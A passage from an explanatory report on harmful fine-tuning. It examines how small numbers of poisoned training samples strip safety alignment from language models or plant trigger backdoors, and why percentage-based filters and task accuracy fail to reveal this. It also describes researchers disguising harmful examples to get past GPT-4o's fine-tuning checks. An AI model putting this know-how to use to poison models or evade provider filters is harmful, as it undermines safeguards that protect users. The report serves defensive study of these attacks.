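Accuracy in the main experiment stayed between 94.95% and 95.76%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 872 sentences, the size used in *Booster*. On a set that size, the best model would have classified seven more sentences correctly than the worst. The model with the highest accuracy had trained on 1,000 poisoned samples.

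This happens because the accuracy test contains only film reviews, while the poisoned samples teach the model how to respond to a different sort of prompt. A model with 7 billion parameters can learn both from one file. At p = 30% the file still holds 3,500 film-review sentences, which is plenty for a task this simple. Accuracy collapsed only in the separate experiment at p = 100%, where the file had no film reviews and accuracy fell to 16.86%.

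The appliance firm would be in the same position. The hundred chats it kept back for testing are about error codes, deliveries and refunds, so the tuned model could handle all of them well even if 50 of the 1,000 training chats were poisoned. The firm would see the damage only if it also tested the model with requests that should be refused, and a firm that believes its data is clean has little reason to do that. A malicious customer also benefits, because a poisoned model still performs legitimate tasks convincingly.

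Other models behave similarly. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that the harmful score of undefended Qwen2.5-7B rose from 66.5 at p = 5% to 70.5 at p = 30%, while accuracy fell only from 95.64% to 95.18%. A provider therefore cannot treat customer satisfaction or its own measurements on the customer's task as evidence that a model is still safe.

### Below 2%, in models of different sizes

Bowen and colleagues tested smaller ratios, which are harder for a filter to catch. Their 5,000-example files contained 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 harmful examples, so the poisoned share p ranged from 0 to 2%. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for five epochs using a form of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory.

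The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, in which a second model grades answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and gives high scores only to answers that comply and are specific and convincing. Each fine-tuned model answered 50 requests, and the researchers subtracted its score before fine-tuning from its score afterward. This corrects for differences in how safe the models were initially, but not for the effect of the book passages that made up the rest of each fine-tuning file.

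Higher poison ratios generally led to more harmful behaviour, and larger models generally learned more of it. Bowen and colleagues regressed the rise in a model's score on the logarithm of its number of parameters, controlling for model series and poison ratio. The slope was 0.037 after one epoch and 0.063 after five, each with a standard error of about 0.02. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a slope of 0.063 means that a model with 70 billion parameters would end up about 0.15 higher on the scale of 0 to 1 than a model from the same series with 7 billion. Doubling a model's size would add about 0.04. These effects are moderate, and a model's size predicts its risk less well than whether its training file contains any poison.

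The other two kinds of poisoned data gave weaker results. For the slanted answers about Joe Biden, the slope after five epochs was 0.040 with a standard error of 0.017. For the code with a backdoor, it was 0.024 with a standard error of 0.016, so that slope could be due to chance.

In Google's Gemma 2 series, by contrast, the larger models picked up less of the harmful behaviour than the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had singled out this series because its results looked unusual, which tends to exaggerate an effect, so they corrected for that. The corrected slope was −0.063, and they put the probability that the reversal is real at 96%. They are unsure how to interpret it. The larger Gemma 2 models may be unusually robust, but the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, was also more vulnerable than other models of about its size, and that alone could make the slope negative. Without Gemma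 2, the link between size and susceptibility after five epochs was statistically significant for all three kinds of data.

Better filters lower p, the share of poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues looked for signs that the disadvantage of larger models disappears as p falls and, after the first epoch, found none for harmful requests. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it includes no values of p between zero and 0.5% (25 poisoned samples in 5,000).

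Other experiments make the rule about size look less general. With maths problems as the task and p = 10%, *Lisa* reports harmful scores without a defence of 53.8 for OPT-2.7B, 52.3 for Llama-2-7B and 46.9 for Mistral-7B, and suggests that stronger models may be less susceptible. This is weak evidence, because the three models come from different developers and the scores are not adjusted for how harmful each model was before fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. After LoRA training on general instructions, Qwen3-8B complied with 23% to 34% of harmful requests and Qwen3-32B with only 13% to 22%, although their rates before training were within a percentage point of each other. The training data contained no poison, so larger models may still learn more from harmful examples while losing less of their alignment when trained on harmless ones. Nobody has yet tested both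 effects in the same set of models.

For the most capable models, the best evidence at a low ratio comes from GPT-4o. OpenAI's checks blocked the versions that Bowen and colleagues trained on plainly harmful examples. When the researchers disguised the examples and kept the poisoned share, p, at 2%, the job went through. Fine-tuning cut GPT-4o's refusal rate on test requests in the same disguise from 94% to 4%.

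### The 2026 measurements

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. In *Beyond Average Safety* (September 2026), Taha Entesari and Mahyar Fazlyab report undefended results for Qwen-3.5-4B. They aligned the model for three epochs on safe answers from BeaverTails, fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on files of N = 1,000 examples, and tested it on 700 harmful prompts. They ran everything three times with different random seeds, and the ± values are standard deviations across those runs.

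| Poison ratio | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5 ± 4.0 | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 47.0 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 43.7 ± 3.7 | 44.5 ± 1.0 | 51.0 ± 4.3 |
| 25% | 51.6 ± 2.0 | 51.7 ± 0.8 | 60.5 ± 2.6 |
| 50% | 54.6 ± 4.2 | 54.5 ± 4.3 | 63.7 ± 4.7 |

The aligned model scored 35.0 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on SST-2 made the score 7.5 points worse when the file had 50 poisoned samples and almost 20 points worse when it had 500. The average doesn't show all of the change. In the aligned model, one answer in ten had an estimated probability of harm above 0.74. That threshold rose to 0.81 at p = 5% and 0.89 at p = 50%.

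Accuracy again fell too little to reveal the rise in harm. On SST-2 it was 98.5% with 5% of the data poisoned and 97.3% with 50% poisoned, a difference of about two sentences in a test of 200. On GSM8K it fell from 66.5% to 63.3%, less than the variation between runs at 50%.

The rise from 42.5 to 43.7 between 5% and 10% is too small to rely on because it is much smaller than the spread between seeds. The experiment has no run with p = 0, so part of the first 7.5 points could come from fine-tuning on film reviews. Judging by *Lisa*, that part is probably small for SST-2. It could be larger for GSM8K, where every score is higher.

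Entesari and Fazlyab tested two larger models only at p = 50%. On SST-2, Qwen-3.5-9B rose from 54.6 after alignment to 67.0, and Llama-3.1-8B from 78.6 to 91.0. Both had been safer before the alignment stage, scoring 43.4 and 55.3. They were already chat models with safety training from their developers, and a few epochs of imitating BeaverTails answers may have weakened that training, much as fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly does. The "aligned" scores for these two models therefore don't represent well what a commercial provider would start with.

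### Comparing the curves

Several groups have measured harmful scores for undefended models over a range of ratios of poisoned data. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a set, using Llama-2-7B and SST-2, the same model and task as *Lisa*.

| Source | Model | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lisa* | Llama-2-7B | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | – | 53.6 | – |
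| *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* | Llama-2-7B | 72.7 | 78.9 | 74.9 | – | – | 82.0 |
| *Safety Anchor* | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5 | 68.7 | 70.1 | – | 70.5 | – |
| *Safety Anchor* | Gemma 1.1 7B | 58.1 | 71.2 | 70.3 | – | 70.6 | – |
| *Beyond Average Safety* | Qwen-3.5-4B | 42.5 | 43.7 | – | 51.6 | – | 54.6 |

In the first four rows, the score is already high at 5% or 10% poison, and adding more raises it little. The drop from 78.9 to 74.9 in the second row shows that single runs are noisy, since there is no good reason for a model to become safer when its file contains twice as much poison.

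For Qwen-3.5-4B, by contrast, most of the rise comes between 10% and 25%, and the curve levels off later. The size of the files may explain this difference. In *Lisa*, p = 5% already meant 250 poisoned samples, the same number as p = 25% in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiment. If the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, the *Lisa* experiment began at about the point where Entesari and Fazlyab's curve started to flatten, and both curves could follow the same pattern.

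Comparing scores down a column of this table doesn't establish that Qwen-3.5-4B is the safest model, because scores differ between experiments even for the same model. Llama-2-7B scores 51.6 in one row and 78.9 in another, with the same task and p. Even within *Lisa*, the undefended score at p = 10% is 51.6 in the main experiment and 46.2 in the one that continued to p = 1.

The choice of test prompts and judge can affect a harm score more than the training does. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, as Meta released it, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. *Beyond Average Safety* reports a harmful score of 55.3 for the same model, also before any further training. The first figure counts only answers that try to do what the request asks. The second counts any answer whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.4, and it uses different prompts. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing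 them directly could suggest that the model had lost most of its refusals.

Changes within one experiment are safer to compare, because the model, prompts and judge stay the same. Even these changes need care when the starting scores are far apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo began at 1.8% in the 2023 tests and could rise by 98 points, whereas Llama-3.1-8B began at 78.6% in 2026 and could rise by at most 21. To find out how much poison its service can tolerate, a provider has to run the experiment on its own model, with its own alignment data and training settings, and include a clean file.

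## Whether the share or the number of poisoned samples matters

Most experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data fix the size of the file, N, and vary p, the share of poisoned samples. This also changes the number of poisoned samples, pN, so the results cannot be used to separate the effects of share and number. When Bowen and colleagues raised p from 0.5% to 2% in files of 5,000 examples, the number rose from 25 to 100. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that an undefended Llama3-8B had a harmful score of 2.2 after training on a clean file of maths problems, 16.2 at p = 10% and 71.3 at p = 50%. With N = 1,000, these shares correspond to 100 and 500 poisoned samples, and the curve has the same shape whether the score is plotted against the share or the number.

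The distinction matters when customers upload files of different sizes. Suppose 50 of the appliance firm's 1,000 chats contain dangerous advice, and so do 50 of a department store's 20,000. The firm's p is 5% and the store's is 0.25%. If the share determines the damage, the store's model is at much less risk. If the number does, both models are at about the same risk, but a provider that accepts any file with p below 1% would reject only the firm's file.

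Another approach is to fix the share of poisoned samples, p, and vary the total number of samples, N. *Virus* (2025) reports that at p = 10%, larger files weaken alignment more, so the share alone cannot explain the effect. But a larger file usually also means more training steps, which could contribute to the result. A cleaner test keeps the number of poisoned samples fixed and adds clean data.

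### Backdoors follow the number

Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues reported this test in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger phrase followed them. Each training file contained ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and harmful answers. Only the last kind was poison, and each file had equal numbers of refusals and poisoned samples. Training lasted one epoch, in batches of 32, at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They then measured how often the model complied with harmful questions that included the trigger.

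Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack's success, which depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples. One model trained on 100 poisoned samples in a file of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests and behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results. In it, the number of poisoned samples needed for a given success rate grows extremely slowly, with log log N, where N is the number of examples in the file. For Llama, a file of 100,000 examples needs only three or four more poisoned samples than a file of 1,000. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so the fit is better evidence that the relationship is nearly flat than that it has this exact form.

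They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. In one set of runs, the trigger made the model answer in German. With files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest file but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. In another set of runs, the trigger made the model answer harmful questions. The amount of clean data again mattered little, although GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method.

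Pre-training gave a similar result. With 250 poisoned documents in the training text, models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters all learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, none of them did.

### Counting the poisoned batches

A short calculation helps to explain why extra clean data might make so little difference. Suppose the provider shuffles each file and trains in batches of B = 10. The chance that all ten examples in a batch are clean is about (1 − p)^B, so the expected number of batches per epoch that contain at least one poisoned sample is

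(N/B) × (1 − (1 − p)^B)

| | Appliance firm | Department store |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (N) | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Poisoned samples (pN) | 50 | 50 |
| Share (p) | 5% | 0.25% |
| Batches per epoch | 100 | 2,000 |
| Batches containing poison | about 40 | about 49 |

The share is 20 times smaller in the store's file, but slightly more training steps include poison, because the 50 samples rarely land in the same batch when there are 2,000 batches. Within a batch, a poisoned sample has the same weight in both files, since the loss is an average over ten examples. The store's extra clean chats can therefore only reverse the poison's effect at other steps, and only if training on them pushes the model back towards refusing.

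Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor, so many poisoned samples in one batch are partly wasted. In a separate experiment, they resumed the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and varied the amount of poison in the poisoned batches. The model needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor when they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth. If the researchers are right, the store's model is at least as exposed as the firm's. With batches of 32, the expected number of such steps would be about 25 for the firm and 48 for the store. They saw the effect only when batches contained a lot of poison, so the difference between 40 and 49 probably matters little.

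### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for users who gave no name. A model fine-tuned on the combined data answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. The number of poisoned examples stayed at 5,000, while their share fell from 100% to just under 5%.

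Clarke and colleagues think the model learns from the contrast between the poisoned and clean lists. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so German could go with either. The clean lists rule out the task, which leaves the name. Two control experiments support this explanation. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture had no effect, and neither did training on a mixture with general instructions in place of all the clean lists.

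The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 produced German answers 18% of the time and 1,500 produced them 70% of the time. Near that minimum, the share also mattered. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rate of German answers in each run was between 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, and at most 2% when there were 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, adding clean ones made no clear difference, even at 400,000.

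One result conflicts with the idea that the number of poisoned steps is decisive. Using 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the researchers tried five batch sizes. With batches of 16, the poison had no effect in any of three runs, while batches of 256 produced rates of 24%, 2% and 24%. By the formula above, an epoch has about 480 poisoned batches at size 16 and about 280 at size 256, so the model learned less when more steps included poison. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the backdoor appears only when a batch contains about one poisoned example on average.

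That cannot be a general requirement. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo formed with batches of a single example, even when fewer than one batch in a thousand contained poison in the largest file. The results probably differ because the GPT-3.5 Turbo poison consisted of actual German answers. A list of numbers gives a much weaker signal, which may be easier to lose among thousands of clean steps. Harmful questions with harmful answers also show the unwanted behavior directly, so the GPT-3.5 Turbo result is probably the better guide for most of the poison a provider is likely to meet.

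### Learning rate, epochs and order

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data on how many poisoned samples an attack needed. In files of 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned samples to get the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo above 80% success when they set OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier to 16, and 90 when they set it to 1. Llama also needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates. A provider therefore cannot name a safe number of poisoned samples without also saying how it will train on them.

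Over three epochs, the appliance firm's model would train on poisoned examples 150 times, counting repeats, in about 120 batches. Clarke and colleagues tested whether repeated examples count for as much as new ones. After one pass through 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists, models gave German answers 84% of the time. After ten passes through a tenth as much data, which took almost the same number of steps, they did so 72% of the time in one set of runs and 77% in another. In this experiment, repeating a poisoned example was nearly as effective as supplying a new one.

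In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that harm in two open-weight models generally rose with the share of harmful data, the learning rate and the number of epochs, whether or not the harmful data had a trigger. Their files always contained 5,000 examples, so the share and number of harmful examples rose together, and the results do not show which one matters.

The position of the poisoned samples in the training file also matters. Souly and colleagues compared shuffled files with files that had all the poison at the beginning or all of it at the end. The backdoor was most successful when the file was shuffled. When the poison came first, later training on clean data weakened the backdoor until almost nothing remained after 100,000 clean examples. When the poison came last, 100 poisoned samples worked well but 20 did not. The researchers have no good explanation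 for why 20 failed, since 20 were enough to plant the backdoor in a model that had not yet trained on the clean data.

Poisoned samples placed at the end of training were much less effective when the learning rate fell steadily, because the last steps then barely changed the weights. Shuffling the data prevents a customer from choosing the order, but it also spreads out the poisoned samples, which was the most effective arrangement.

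### Harm without a trigger

All the evidence so far that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share comes from backdoors. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 2025 experiments, says the pre-training result concerns "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors." The share could matter more for a general loss of refusals, because clean data has more chance to counteract it.

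A model with a backdoor complies with harmful questions when the trigger is present and refuses them when it is absent, so the refusals in a training file do not contradict the poisoned samples. This is why the Llama backdoor could form even though each file had as many refusals as poisoned samples. Without a trigger, 50 harmful questions with compliant answers and 50 similar questions with refusals would train the model to respond in opposite ways to the same kind of prompt.

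In a smaller experiment from the 2025 paper, Souly and colleagues took copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the German backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these contrary examples greatly weakened the backdoor, whereas nearly 10,000 ordinary examples mixed into the original file had not prevented it. The content of the clean data seems to matter more than the amount, although it probably also helped that the contrary examples came after the poison.

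Nobody appears to have published a direct test for harmful fine-tuning, which would put the same 50 plainly harmful question-and-answer pairs, with no trigger, into clean files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues used examples that weaken refusals without containing anything harmful. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 1,000 of these damaging examples and added between 500 and 2,000 ordinary ones, either dialogue summaries or maths problems. In other runs, they kept the file at 1,000 examples and varied the share of damaging ones. They gave each model 520 harmful requests, counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase, and had a second model rate the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5.

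| Damaging examples | Ordinary examples | Share damaging | Not refused | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | None | 100% | 94% | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 summaries | 50% | 86% | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 maths problems | 50% | 81% | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 summaries | 33% | 96% | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 maths problems | 33% | 56% | 1.53 |

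The number of damaging examples clearly mattered. When they made up half the file, the model failed to refuse 15% of requests with 500 damaging examples and more than 80% with 1,000. The ordinary data also helped, lowering the average harmfulness rating from 2.47 to below 2 in most of the mixtures. Many answers apparently no longer contained a refusal but were not very harmful.

The comparison is rough because the ordinary examples may have differed in kind between the two sets of runs, and the results are noisy. For example, adding 500 summaries reduced the rate of unrefused requests to 79%, but adding 2,000 left it at 96%. Neither the share nor the number of poisoned samples seems to be enough to predict this kind of harm.

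Dilution may also hide harm without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chats and code with security flaws. Training on such code alone can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. With up to 90% flawed code in the mixture, the model gave bad answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% flawed code and 25.0% with 90%. None of the training examples contained a deliberate trigger, but the prompt resembled the flawed examples closely enough to bring out the bad answers.

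The researchers varied the share of poisoned samples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of their number. But it suggests that if the department store's 50 bad chats were about gas hobs, its 19,950 good ones might keep the assistant safe on general test questions while it still gives dangerous advice about hobs.

### What a percentage limit allows

Suppose a provider accepts a file only if it believes that p, the share of poisoned samples, is at most 1%. This limit allows 10 poisoned samples in a file of 1,000, 200 in one of 20,000 and 1,000 in one of 100,000. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, so the limit would block it in files of fewer than 5,000 examples and let it through in files of more than 9,000. To allow fewer than 50 poisoned samples in a file of 100,000, the provider would have to set the limit below 0.05%.

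A defence that works when 1% of a 1,000-example file is poisoned has been tested against ten poisoned samples. At the same percentage, a file of 100,000 examples would contain 1,000 poisoned samples, so a provider that accepts files of that size needs to test the defence at that size and percentage.

A limit on the number of poisoned examples would deal with backdoors more directly, but it is hard to enforce. If a filter wrongly flags one clean example in a thousand, it will flag about 100 in a clean file of 100,000. A provider that rejected every file with 50 or more flagged examples would turn away most of its large customers. It would have to remove or review the flagged examples instead, and it still would not know how many poisoned ones the filter had missed.

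A percentage limit makes more sense if the provider also fixes the number of training steps. The expected number of times the model trains on a poisoned example is then the number of steps multiplied by the batch size B and the poisoned share p, regardless of the file size N. At 2,000 steps with batches of ten, a 1% limit allows an expected 200 exposures whether the file has 1,000 examples or 100,000. Lowering the limit to 0.25% would reduce that to 50. The drawback is that customers with large files could not train on all their data, since 2,000 steps would cover only a fifth of a 100,000-example file.

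## Why a little harmful data undoes alignment

Fifty poisoned samples can outweigh 950 ordinary ones because the ordinary ones rarely teach the model anything about refusing.

### Two gradients in one update

The customer's file contains ordinary task examples and poisoned samples, so its loss has two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − p) L_task(θ) + p L_harm(θ)

L_task is the average loss on the ordinary examples and L_harm is the average loss on the poisoned ones. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient splits into the same two parts as the loss, and Nguyen and colleagues write the update for a single batch as the sum of a benign part and a harmful part.

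Let L_align be the loss on the provider's alignment data, which stays low as long as the model refuses harmful requests. A small step of size η changes it by roughly

ΔL_align ≈ −η [(1 − p) ∇L_align·∇L_task + p ∇L_align·∇L_harm]

The dot product of two gradients is positive when training on one kind of data also lowers the loss on the other. A compliant answer to a harmful question is the opposite of a refusal, so ∇L_align·∇L_harm is normally negative, and training on the poisoned data raises the alignment loss. Labelling film reviews has little to do with refusing requests, so ∇L_align·∇L_task should be close to zero, and multiplying it by 0.95 keeps it there. The poisoned term is then almost the only one that affects refusals. A small p slows the damage, but nothing else reverses it.

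The task gradient also shrinks as the model learns the task. If the model gives the correct token a probability of q, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score has size 1 − q. Suppose that after a few epochs the model gives the right film-review label a probability of 0.99, but gives the first word of a compliant answer to a harmful question only 0.01. With p = 0.05, the gradient at these tokens is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 from the task and 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 from the poison, about five times as large. This calculation leaves out how the scores depend on the weights, and the poison's gradient shrinks too once the model learns to comply. The appliance firm's chats are less predictable than one-word labels, so their gradient would stay larger, but this would do little to protect the model because few of the chats contain a refusal.

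In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured gradients of this kind in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model extra safety training, used the resulting weight changes as a "safety direction", and checked whether training on other data would move the weights along or against that direction. In the first 16 layers, harmful question-and-answer pairs and GSM8K maths problems both moved the weights against it. The task term is therefore not exactly zero, and here it adds to the damage.

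When they repeated the measurement on a copy they had already trained to comply with harmful requests, neither kind of data moved the weights much in either direction, although the model could still learn from the maths problems. This fits how harmful scores level off as p rises. They compared two fixed models and did not follow one through training on a mixed file, so they did not establish when the poisoned data begins to dominate.

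Some harmless examples have gradients that resemble those of harmful ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports this for code with security flaws, whose gradients can align with those of harmful behaviour unrelated to programming. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether such examples are necessary for the damage. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that complied with none of their harmful test requests and fine-tuned all its weights on 100 examples from Alpaca. Compliance rose to 83% with random examples, and to 54% with the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Because only the training examples differed, this is causal evidence that the resemblance worsens the damage but is not required for it.

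Their training was unusually harsh, as it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66% to 52%. With LoRA, which commercial providers are more likely to use, 100 random examples raised compliance to only 24.5% and did not lower the MMLU score. With 5,000 examples, LoRA raised compliance to 58.8%.

### Forgetting refusals and recovering knowledge

Huang and colleagues tracked the alignment loss in Llama-2-7B as they fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with different proportions, p, of harmful data. In the aligned model, the loss rose with p. In a copy that had not been aligned, the loss started high and stayed high.

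Huang and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal representations. They ran the alignment data through the model before and after fine-tuning and computed the distance between the two sets of attention-layer outputs. This distance, called embedding drift, grew with p, and it grew more in the aligned model than in the unaligned one. At high p, the representations all moved in roughly the same direction. They call drift a plausible cause of the rise in harmful score because the two grow together, but harmful training could produce both without one causing the other.

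In another experiment, the aligned model was trained on either harmful data alone or film reviews alone, and its harmful score and loss were measured at intervals. With harmful data, the harmful score rose, and the loss fell on both the training examples and harmful examples the model had never seen. With film reviews, the harmful score barely changed and the loss on harmful examples rose slightly.

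The analysis by Nguyen and colleagues helps explain why the effect spreads to unseen examples. How much training on one example changes the loss on a test example depends partly on how similarly a change in the model's weights affects its outputs on the two. Two harmful questions whose answers both begin with "Sure, here is" have a lot in common in this respect, while a harmful question and a film review have little.

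Huang and colleagues call the rise in alignment loss "forgetting" and the fall in harmful loss "revitalization" of harmful knowledge. The distinction matters because a model that stops refusing is dangerous only if it has also learned harmful information. The ten harmful examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023 were too few to teach it about topics ranging from malware to fraud, so most of that knowledge must have come from pre-training.

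*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes a case study of GPT-2 medium that gives more direct evidence that alignment leaves harmful knowledge in place. Safety training left the internal vectors that promote toxic text in the model and only shifted its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input, away from them. Shifting the activations back restored the toxicity.

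The ability to refuse may similarly survive harmful fine-tuning. After breaking their models with 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues trained them on just ten refusals, and compliance fell to zero. They also decoded the model's likely first word from each layer's activations. In the damaged model, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and later layers, but the compliance signal grew larger, so "forgetting" may be too strong a word. The quick recovery doesn't prove that the ability survived, though, because a model that had never learned to refuse might also learn it from a handful of examples.

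Two of their other tests are less convincing than they look. In one, they copied the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This doesn't show that the final layer controls the switch between refusing and complying, as they conclude. A language model computes its next word directly from those activations, so copying them was bound to transfer nearly all of the difference, wherever in the network it arose.

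They also made the damaged model start its answers with "I'm sorry", which cut compliance from 86% to 35%. They took this as a sign that the model's knowledge of safety had survived. But the same trick works on models that never had safety training.

### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested how base models respond when their answers are forced to begin with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions when it answered freely, and to 2.1% when every answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model learns from ordinary writing that text beginning with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions.

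Alignment can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment, and they found several signs of it in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also fed harmful answers to the aligned and base models one token at a time and compared the models' next-token predictions, which differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that.

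Finally, they wrote the start of a harmful answer and let the aligned model continue. It produced harmful content 42% of the time when given five tokens and 57% when given 40, compared with almost never when it answered freely. Because they set the opening tokens themselves, the result shows that these tokens have a large causal effect on the rest of the answer.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the alignment data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer, so the model gets no practice at stopping midway. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. Once an answer has begun with "I cannot fulfill", even an unaligned model can predict much of what follows. The probability q that it assigns to those tokens is already high, so the gradient, which scales with 1 − q,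 is small and alignment training changes little there.

The proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each later token. In the paper's measurements, two Llama base models gave the next token a probability of around 0.5 once an answer had begun. That is high for ordinary prose but far from certain, so the effect is probably weaker than in the proof.

Shallow alignment is easy to undo because harmful training most changes the model's predictions for the opening tokens, where shallow alignment is concentrated. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples in batches of 64. The aligned model assigned a very low probability to the first words of a compliant answer, so the loss and the gradient were largest there. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

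To test whether these changes cause the damage, they altered the training loss to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens of each answer close to those of the aligned model. The limit on later tokens was much looser. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | First five tokens held close |
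|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The model still learned to summarise dialogues and write database queries almost as well as with ordinary training, but it solved 37.4% of the maths problems instead of 41.7%. This is strong evidence that changes at the start of the answer cause much of the damage.

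It also suggests why harmless data weakens refusals. Summaries and helpful answers start with the requested content, so training on them makes the model more likely to start answering at once. The appliance firm's staff probably answer nearly every chat this way. If that tendency carries over to harmful questions, it displaces the few opening tokens that were keeping the model safe.

This account doesn't explain why some harmless datasets do more damage than others. Training on solutions to maths problems did far less harm than training on summaries, although neither kind of answer begins with a refusal. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the other model Qi and colleagues tested, gave harmful answers to less than 3% of requests after ordinary training on any of the three harmless datasets.

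The opening tokens are only part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When they then supplied five harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42%. It also lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety. Lyu and colleagues showed that a short harmful passage can turn an answer harmful even when inserted after a long stretch of refusal.

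How deep alignment goes depends on how the provider trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly on average.

### Directions in the model's activations

Another explanation concerns how the model represents refusal internally. Researchers calculate a "refusal direction" by averaging a layer's activations over a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction from a model's activations suppresses refusals of harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Both tests change the activations directly, so the direction does influence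 refusals.

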